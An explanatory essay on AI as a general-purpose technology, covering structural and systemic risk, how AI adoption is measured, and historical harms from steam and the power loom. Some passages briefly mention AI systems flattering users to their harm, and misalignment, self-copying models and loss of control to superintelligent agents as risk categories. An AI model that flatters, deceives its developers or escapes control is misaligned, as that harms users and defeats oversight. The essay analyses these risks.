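# Economic and institutional risks from the spread of AI as a general-purpose technology

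## What is a general-purpose technology, and what makes a risk structural?

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). Economists credit such technologies with much of long-run growth. These technologies also change who earns what and which firms and countries lead, and some of those changes do harm. This harm can occur even when every machine works properly and nobody intends it, so fixing faults and punishing wrongdoers will not always prevent it.

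### The three marks

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. On their account, such a technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the fields that adopt it. These traits reinforce one another. A cheaper engine is worth installing in more places, and each new use gives somebody a reason to build a better engine. Most technologies have all three traits to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree. It describes a technology's role in the economy, unlike "general-purpose AI", which is the regulators' term for a model that can do many kinds of task.

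A general-purpose technology affects productivity growth for longer than other technologies do. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The dynamo, which generates electric current, affected growth for much longer because people kept finding new uses for the current. Suppose a new tool saves every worker two per cent of their time and takes ten years to reach everyone. Productivity then grows about 0.2 percentage points faster each year for a decade, after which growth returns to its old rate. With a general-purpose technology, each round of improvement starts another wave of adoption before the last one has ended, so the disruption presumably comes in waves too.

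In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. They find that adoption is high and growing, related products are multiplying and the core models are improving fast, although most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. On this point they rely on earlier work by Baily's group, so their conclusion is hardly independent. The fuller evidence is in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026).

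The case is strongest for improvement. A developer can raise a model's test scores just by spending more on chips and data, so Baily and colleagues ask whether the same inputs now yield more, and find that they do. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so a unit of computation became nearly sixty times cheaper.

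It is harder to judge whether AI leads to further invention. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT, a conversational front end to models that people had previously reached through Python programs or a developers' website. They also count software that connects models to robots, and agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Much of this comes from the AI and software industries, whereas the 1995 definition requires invention in the fields that use the technology. There is less evidence of that. In case studies of the information sector, health care, finance and electricity, companies were experimenting with ways to cut costs, and some of the attempts had so far been disappointing.

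Baily and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right for a technology this young. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find only small effects on American productivity and jobs so far, and they date most of the recent rise in productivity growth to before generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, partly because AI also speeds up research. They cite its use on protein structures and the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Steam engines did little to speed up research directly, so earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI's pace.

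### Three ways of seeing AI

Many people who worry about AI do not start from economics. The political scientist Allan Dafoe compared three starting points in a 2020 essay written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

From the superintelligence perspective, the danger is that people lose control of an AI agent whose abilities far exceed those of humans. This view is most useful if AI improves itself in a rapid burst. The ecology perspective focuses on a large and varied population of systems rather than a single agent. Some of these systems are like agents and others are more like services or corporations, and together they outdo humans at strategically important tasks. Dafoe cites Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, which describes a world where machine workers have displaced humans economically without a superintelligence taking over. From the general-purpose technology perspective, even mundane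 AI matters. Better sensors, digital platforms and robots could lower the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers), make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in a few large firms and unsettle the balance between nuclear powers.

Dafoe holds that these views "are not mutually exclusive". Superintelligence would be enough to put humanity's existence at risk, but it may not be necessary, and the other two perspectives show other ways this could happen. They also draw attention to what Dafoe calls risk factors, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Dafoe makes a comparison with cancer, where a policy that reduces smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. Someone who fears superintelligence above all still has reason to care about the economy and the international order in which it would appear.

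The views do compete for money and attention. The Future of Humanity Institute essay concedes that the more weight one gives to superintelligence, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. On the general-purpose view, a much wider set of institutions matters, and social scientists are needed as well as engineers.

Dafoe rearranged the scheme in a later handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, which describes AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. The later categories are roughly special cases of the earlier ones, so they are largely compatible. An intelligence technology, for example, would still have most of the properties of a general-purpose one. One property important for what follows is that the people who will lose from such a technology are often hard to identify beforehand, which makes it hard to insure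 them or bargain with them.

### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 analysts mostly divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI for a bad purpose, such as fraud with a faked voice. Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm that a system's makers or users could in principle have prevented, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. In each case, someone with better motives or greater care would have averted the harm, and policy aims at that person.

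The combustion engine shows that some harms come from neither misuse nor accidents. A getaway driver misuses the engine, and a motorist whose brakes fail has an accident. But the engine also contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, and Dafoe wrote in the 2020 essay that it is hard to fault any individual or group for these. The engines worked properly, and a commuter who gave up driving would not have brought the shops back to the town centre. A carmaker that closed its factory would have lost its customers to a rival. Armoured warfare fits less well, because somebody ordered each invasion. But no one person caused the change that gave fast attacks an advantage, and even peaceful governments had to prepare for it.

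A structural risk is a risk of harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors and would remain even if any one person or system were corrected. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

AI could make war more likely by changing the incentives states face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is, and the argument rests on incentives, not on any actual case.

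Structural conditions also affect how people build AI. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

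Google DeepMind took up the idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which Dafoe co-authored. The paper distinguishes four areas of risk from highly capable AI. It keeps misuse and splits accidents into misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the AI does not know that its outputs will cause harm. The fourth area, structural risk, covers harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

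"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines structural risks but then sets them aside. It describes them as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for a developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. Some technical work would still help. For instance, if developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, regulators could require particular targets. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because of what an AI company can do, which is no reason to think structural risks are smaller or less likely. Most of the work on structural risks is left to others.

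### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" has at least three established meanings, and none quite matches structural risk, though some writers use the two terms as synonyms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines "systemic risks" as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Its discussion of them covers labour markets and human autonomy. The report's other two categories are malicious use and malfunctions. Systemic risk is the closest of the three to structural risk, but the report defines it by how widely people use AI and does not address whether one actor could have prevented the harm.

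"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the EU AI Act. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread along the chain of firms that build on them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full an explanatory recital that lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves among these risks. A terrorist's use of a leading model to make a pathogen is therefore a systemic risk under the Act, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class it as misuse. If millions of firms cut jobs by using cheap, ordinary models, the Act's definition,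 read literally, might not cover the result.

The meaning in finance is older. For Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, systemic financial risk arises when one institution's choices impose costs on others and trouble spreads. They trace it to five sources:

- banks that owe money on demand but hold assets they cannot sell quickly
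- many institutions' exposure to the same shock
- chains of obligations between them
- services with very few suppliers
- heavy borrowing

A bank run is systemic in the banker's sense, and it is also structural because the bank fails even though each depositor acts sensibly. A slow fall in wages over twenty years could be structural without being systemic in that sense.

A looser definition of systemic risk covers more kinds of harm. Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's wording, reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, pollution, warfare and harm to animals. They recorded the risks described in the literature without judging whether they were plausible.

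### A kind of risk, or a way of looking?

The term "structural" is similarly broad. Uber's engineers disabled a safety device, which looks like negligence, but they did so under competitive pressure, which looks structural. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author accept both descriptions in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argue that structural risk is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural. One can ask how much incentives contributed to a given danger, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would. They also keep two narrower categories, which overlap with misuse and accident: AI risks with structural causes, and risks such as nuclear war that are not really about AI but that AI makes worse.

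A commenter on that post objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. Another comment described the law's scale of blame, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence down to pure accident. The scale is a useful corrective because talk of incentives can become an excuse. But it grades individuals, so it is little help with a harm to which a million people each contributed a blameless amount.

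Part of the disagreement comes from treating two tests as one. The first is about blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, wrote in a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The second is the DeepMind definition, under which a harm is structural if changing one actor would not have prevented it. The two tests give different results if, for example, five companies all skip the same safety precaution and any one of them could cause the disaster. All five are to blame, so the harm is not structural on the first test, but it is on the second because reforming one company would leave most of the danger in place.

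The answer also depends on whether one asks about a single event or a pattern of events. That pedestrian might well have lived if somebody had left the automatic braking on, so the single crash fails the DeepMind test. But Uber and its rivals would still have been under pressure to cut corners, so the tendency of these firms to have such crashes passes the test.

"Structural" describes a kind of risk, as long as we apply it to patterns of harm and accept that the category has a blurred edge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category, so we can't say precisely what share are structural. How much one actor can change a structural risk depends partly on how many actors there are. One motorist among hundreds of millions can do nothing about sprawl, but when a few companies supply most of an economy's AI, a decision by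 one of them may change the risk considerably.

The spread of AI could do this kind of harm in six main ways. Workers may lose tasks to AI faster than they can find others. Firms and public bodies may come to rely on so few suppliers that they fail together. The investment boom in chips and data centres may end in a financial crisis. Cheap AI-generated work may overwhelm courts, schools and government offices. People whose labour is no longer needed may lose the political influence that came with it. Countries that adopt AI sooner or more thoroughly may gain power over those that do not, and such shifts in power tend to cause disputes.

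## How do such technologies spread, and how fast is AI spreading?

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users join. Economists use "adoption" to mean one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and "diffusion" to mean the spread of adoption through a society. Diffusion has breadth (the number of users) and depth (how much they use the technology and for what). AI has gained users very quickly, but most still use it lightly, so how fast it is spreading depends a good deal on whether one measures breadth or depth.

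### The S-curve

On a graph, the share of people or firms using a new technology tends to trace a stretched letter S. One explanation is contagion: people take up the technology because existing users persuade them or show them what it can do. Frank Bass, who studied sales of household appliances, put this into a formula in 1969. Each year a fraction p of those who have not yet adopted do so without any user's example, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. A further fraction, equal to q times the share who have already adopted, do so by imitation. The share of eventual users who have adopted after t years is then

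F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, only 1.2 per cent of eventual users have adopted after one year, and 14 per cent after five. New adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p+q) ≈ 9.0 years, when nearly half the eventual users have adopted and new users are joining at a rate of 10.5 per cent of the eventual total a year. Doubling the strength of imitation to q = 0.8 brings the peak forward to about 5.4 years and raises it to 20.5 per cent a year. The final number of users is the same, but at the peak society has to absorb new users about twice as fast.

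The other explanation is that each firm adopts once its own gain exceeds the cost, whatever other firms do. Suppose a system costs $20,000 a year and saves a firm $400 a year per employee. Only firms with more than fifty employees would gain from adopting it. If the price fell to $2,000, any firm with more than five employees would gain. When most firms stand to gain a middling amount and the price falls steadily, a few firms adopt at first, then many, then the few that remain, so adoption again follows an S-curve.

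In this example, the first buyers would be about 5 per cent of American firms but would employ almost three-quarters of the workforce, based on firm sizes in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Adoption could therefore look rare in a count of firms but widespread when firms are weighted by employment.

AI's spread shows signs of both mechanisms. Large firms use it most, as the threshold account predicts. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) plots official American figures, which show that by October 2026, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1 per cent of firms with five to nine. But firms with fewer than five employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine, presumably because a chatbot subscription costs little and the owner can decide alone.

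*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp rise in AI use after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025. The assistant was free to download and cheap to run, which fits the threshold account. It also became the top-rated free app in Apple's American store within days, which fits the contagion account. Historians of technology tend to combine the two accounts. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes early adopters showing others what is possible, while most people wait until the usefulness is obvious and the price has come down.

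A rush of adoption is easier to foresee when a technology spreads by contagion, because use builds gradually from a visible base of users. But a sharp fall in price or a jump in reliability can push many firms past their thresholds for adoption within months, because they were all waiting for the same change.

S-curves are also much easier to fit to past data than to extend into the future. F is a share of *eventual* users, and nobody knows how many there will be until growth has slowed. That number also changes if the technology keeps improving. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large American firms cutting back on AI, but a year later the dip no longer mattered. Although the Census Bureau had broadened its question in between, the share of these firms using AI under the new wording rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in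 October.

### Why use comes before effect

A technology can have many users long before it changes an economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this delay by dividing the process into four stages. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then decide to use the products, and finally use spreads and deepens as organisations change around it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

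Before a hospital can use a model that summarises medical consultations, somebody has to build it into the records system and make it reliable enough for patients' notes. Doctors then have to try it and learn when to distrust it. The hospital must then decide who checks the notes, who answers for mistakes, and what the people who used to type the notes will do instead. A better model helps with reliability but does little to settle these last questions. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve much the same in November 2026.

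Complementary investment is the spending on new processes, skills, software and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity partly because they needed so much of this investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that it also distorts productivity statistics, in a pattern they named the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm has a hundred workers who make 100 units of goods a year. It adopts AI and assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by a tenth. The ten are building a better-organised firm, but statisticians mostly do not count that as output. When they return to their old jobs, the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although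 the real gain over the starting level is a fifth. Official figures therefore understate the benefit at first and later overstate the growth. The understatement is worst while firms are rapidly increasing this kind of investment, because the value of the new assets they are building then exceeds the return on the old ones.

Managers' reports are at least compatible with the early part of such a curve. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

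Disappointing figures fit the J-curve, but they also fit the simpler theory that AI is not yet doing much. Executives in that survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is hardly enough to transform a company. Better evidence for the J-curve would be heavy spending by firms on retraining and new procedures now, followed by an upturn in those same firms later. The Census Bureau has begun asking firms about such spending. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that firms that use AI across more of their operations perform better, though this may only mean that well-run firms adopt more AI.

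### How many workers and firms use AI?

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 45 to 62 per cent, and the share of workers using it in their jobs from 33 to 45 per cent, according to Equitable Growth's summary of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

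The full paper goes beyond these totals and measures AI use task by task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) identified each worker's occupation, then showed the worker the ten most important tasks listed for it in a US government database. They asked which of these tasks the worker did and which AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered over four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

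Bick and colleagues describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but more than 70 per cent of workers used it in only 16 per cent of occupations. Use was lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and the highest share for any task was 61.3 per cent, for reading documents for technical information. Even in occupations where most workers used AI, such as computer research at 87.3 per cent, different people used it for different parts of the job.

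Many forecasts rest on exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure is a poor guide to who uses AI, accounting for between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use between occupations, depending on the measure. Medical secretaries had a predicted rate of AI use of 61 per cent but an actual rate of 16.8 per cent, probably because they handle private records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers had an actual rate of 49 per cent, about twice the predicted rate, though this figure is less certain because the sample of 14,000 people was spread over so many occupations that each had few people.

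Workers with the same tasks differed widely in how much they used AI, and age, education and sex explained little of the difference. Experience seemed to explain more. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks, and people whose jobs encouraged them to use it were more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning the tool takes an initial effort, after which each further use takes little. This applies the threshold account to a single person, and it implies that people will keep finding more uses for AI for a while even if the models stop improving. But people who like AI may both start earlier and use it more, which would produce some of the same pattern.

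Firms started from a lower base. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026), and by late 2025 about 10 per cent had. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which immediately raised the figure. With the new wording, it reached 19.8 per cent by early May 2026, with 39.7 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By early October it was 24.6 per cent, according to data from the same survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

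AI use within these firms is also shallow, as Carollo and colleagues noted. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Adoption was much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where between 50 and 60 per cent used AI.

### Why the measurements disagree

Several careful surveys of the same country at about the same time gave answers from 18 to 78 per cent.

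| Measure (United States, late 2025) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighting each firm by its number of employees | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% | Allen |
| Workers at firms where executives report using language models | 54% | Allen |
| Workers at firms where executives report using any AI | 78% | Allen |

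Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, yet firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms and 56 per cent of employment. Allen thought this was probably the main reason for the gap. But weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest rows, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who was asked.

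The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, measured use jumped from about 10 to 17 per cent, although firms had hardly changed their use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to explain why. European firms that use AI mostly use it for marketing, administration and accounts, and the share of firms using it for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. If the same ratio held in America, 34 per cent of firms would have been using AI in early 2025. Measured use under the reworded question was only half that. One likely reason is that the European questionnaire lists eight specific technologies, which reminds respondents of things they would not have thought to call AI.

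Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may know of projects that a clerk filling in a form does not, but may also feel pressure to appear modern. Some employees use AI without telling anyone. Bonney and colleagues found workers using it in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it as a business. In late 2025 about one Census respondent in ten did not know whether their firm used AI. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that the share answering "do not know" then rose to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

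Surveys of workers also disagree. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* cites a Pew Research Center finding from October 2025 that about one in five American workers used AI on the job. The rate in the Real-Time Population Survey a month later was twice as high. That survey recruits from an online panel, whose members might be more enthusiastic about technology than most people. However, its figures for ChatGPT use agree with those from a survey that sampled from postal addresses and included people without internet access.

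Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit, but they miss any use that is free. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put use at 46.6 per cent of businesses, based on company spending. Ramp's data cover only the companies it has records for, which may not resemble American business as a whole. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts only paid AI services, which leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. It also distinguishes adopters, which have paid at least once, from users, which are paying now. The number of adopters therefore cannot fall, even if businesses stop paying.

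Chat logs, the records that AI companies keep of conversations, show what people ask for in far more detail than a questionnaire could, but not who is asking. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task counts from the logs of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract is doing legal work, but software that classifies the conversation by its text alone labels it as editing. Logs also exclude people who never use AI, so they cannot be used to calculate an adoption rate.

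Estimates for the whole world depend on cruder methods. Microsoft uses telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Its estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI rose from 16.3 to 17.8 per cent during the first quarter of 2026, according to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The estimate for the second quarter was 18.8 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), which describes a Microsoft report on 147 economies.

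Misra and colleagues, who designed the measure, start with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT or Gemini, ignoring people who use their computer for less than 90 minutes a month. They multiply this by an index of how many people in the country have a computer, then scale it up to include phones, assuming that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as ordinary web traffic. Finally they subtract the people counted twice, assuming that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are independent. If 20 per cent of people use AI on a computer and 15 per cent on a phone, the overlap is 3 per cent and the total is 32 per cent. People who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, which would make the true total lower. Where unusually few users agree to share data, the researchers blend the country's figure with the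 world average. A country with half the normal rate of sharing and a raw figure of 40 per cent would come out at 27.5 per cent if the world average were 15 per cent.

Microsoft's method gave 31.3 per cent for the United States in the first quarter of 2026, about half the population survey's May figure. The survey counts anyone who says they use generative AI, which can include someone who asks a chatbot one question on a phone. Microsoft's method relies on visits to listed sites, so it may miss AI built into other programs. The trend in its estimates is probably more informative than their level, since the same assumptions apply each quarter.

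### Is AI spreading faster than the PC and the internet?

AI has probably gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In an earlier paper from the same population survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming measured adoption from the date of each technology's first mass-market product. About 20 per cent of American adults used a personal computer after three years and about 20 per cent used the internet after two, while roughly twice that share used generative AI after two. *Working with AI* (2025) is one of many later studies to repeat the comparison. At work, however, AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

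The result depends somewhat on the start dates chosen, since hobbyists had home computers several years before IBM released its PC in 1981, and firms were using machine learning long before ChatGPT. Cost matters more. A PC cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, so few people bought one just to try it. Because the PC, the internet and the smartphone have already spread, anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. AI adoption rates therefore include many people whose level of interest would not have led them to buy a PC back then.

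The case that AI is spreading unusually fast is much weaker when measured by how often people use it. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 per cent had used it daily in the previous week. Early PCs were presumably used more regularly, since a firm that spent thousands of dollars on a computer for a bookkeeper would have expected it to be in use most days, but this is an inference because comparable records of early PC users' hours are scarce. Daily use of AI had grown by about a third in a year, almost exactly as fast as use of any kind. The share of users who used it daily therefore stayed at about 29 per cent, which means that AI was gaining users but the typical user was not using it more heavily.

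These figures end in November 2025 and may already be out of date. Averages also obscure heavy users. Allen points out that a few fields, such as software engineering, might account for enough use to justify much of the investment in AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that the companies making AI models already produce a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Some occupations may be well into the later stages of the chain while most of the economy is still at the trial stage.

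### Speed and adjustment

The harm a technology does as it spreads depends on how fast it spreads relative to how fast people and institutions can adjust. The two Bass curves can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that full adoption will force one worker in ten to change occupation, in step with the spread of the technology, and that employers and colleges can move at most 1.5 per cent of the workforce into new occupations each year. On the slower curve, the share of workers who must move peaks at about 1.05 per cent a year, so all of them can. On the faster curve, it peaks at about 2.05 per cent, and by the seventh year about one worker in a hundred is waiting to move. This backlog eventually clears, and both economies end up in the same place.

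How deeply AI must be adopted before it causes harm depends on the harm. A firm that wants to run with half its staff must go through every stage of adoption, including the slow reorganisation at the end, which gives its workers some time. A student can have a chatbot write an essay without any reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI companions, and the harm some people suffered from chatbots that flattered them, surprised most observers. Those effects required only a product and a willing user. Shallow use by hundreds of millions of people can therefore strain schools and families well before AI affects productivity statistics.

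The slow steps may also get faster. AI can write some of the software that connects it to a company's records and help train the staff who will use it, so complementary investment may cost less than it did for electricity or computers, though how much less is uncertain. If a competitor succeeds with AI, managers who would rather wait may have to adopt it sooner.

Firms' plans give some warning of how fast AI will spread. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) finds that American firms have mostly followed through on what they told the Census Bureau. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 per cent said they expected to be using AI within six months. The share using it was 19.8 per cent in early May and 24.6 per cent by early October. But the bureau asks only about the next six months, which is too little warning for planning training that takes years, such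 as a nurse's or an electrician's.

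## What harm did steam, electricity and computers do as they spread?

Steam, electricity and computers all made the countries that adopted them richer, though usually only after decades. The harm they did in the meantime varied widely. In Britain, machines ruined the largest trade in the cotton industry, while most workers in America's newly electrified factories seem to have gained. Computers reduced the number of middle-wage jobs and may still be doing so.

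### Steam and the factory in Britain

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay after allowing for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who, in his book on the English working class, accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

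Robert Allen attributes both the pause in wage growth and its end to the supply of capital. The new machines made capital more valuable, so its owners' incomes rose. Owners did most of the saving, and their profits paid for more machines. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. On his account, the pause was part of how the economy grew, and it ended without deliberate intervention.

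Other historians doubt that workers did so badly. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reworked the output figure by the same method and got 39 per cent instead of 46. The wage figure is even less certain. Real wages rose by 12, 18, 35 or 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, depending on whose records of pay and prices one uses. In the highest estimate, by Gregory Clark, wages rose faster than output, but Robert Allen rejects Clark's figures and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

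Crafts makes a different objection, which holds even if the gloomier wage records are right. Economists can measure wages against the price of what workers buy or the price of what the economy produces. Suppose a weaver earns £1 a week and the price of cloth halves. The employer must now sell twice as much cloth to pay that wage, but the weaver's family is hardly better off if it spends most of its money on bread and rent. Something similar happened in Britain, where cotton goods became much cheaper and many were exported. By 1840, output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level. Wages had risen by 40 per cent measured against the price of output, but by only 27 per cent against the cost of living.

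The first of those wage figures is the right one for calculating labour's share of national income, which Crafts estimates was 61 per cent in 1770 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits took a much larger share over that period, but at the expense of landowners' rents. We can therefore be fairly confident that living standards lagged behind output, but much less confident that factory owners took a growing share of what workers had once received.

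Steam is also hard to blame for the lag. Crafts estimates that it added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt patented his engine in 1769. The population was also growing unusually fast, which in earlier times would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so workers might have been even poorer without the new industries.

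### The hand-loom weavers

Machines at first brought prosperity to hand-loom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and for some twenty years they earned two or three times a labourer's wage.

Hand-loom weavers' high pay also made it worthwhile to replace them. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Robert Allen (2017) calculates that a power loom could compete at the prices of the time if its shuttle crossed the cloth 33 times a minute. If weavers had still earned their old, lower wages, the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute, a speed engineers reached only around 1820. Inventors could therefore sell a slow, early machine and improve it later.

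The table combines Robert Allen's figures for looms and weavers with pay figures from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power | Weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 240d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75d (in 1830) |
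| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% | no figure |

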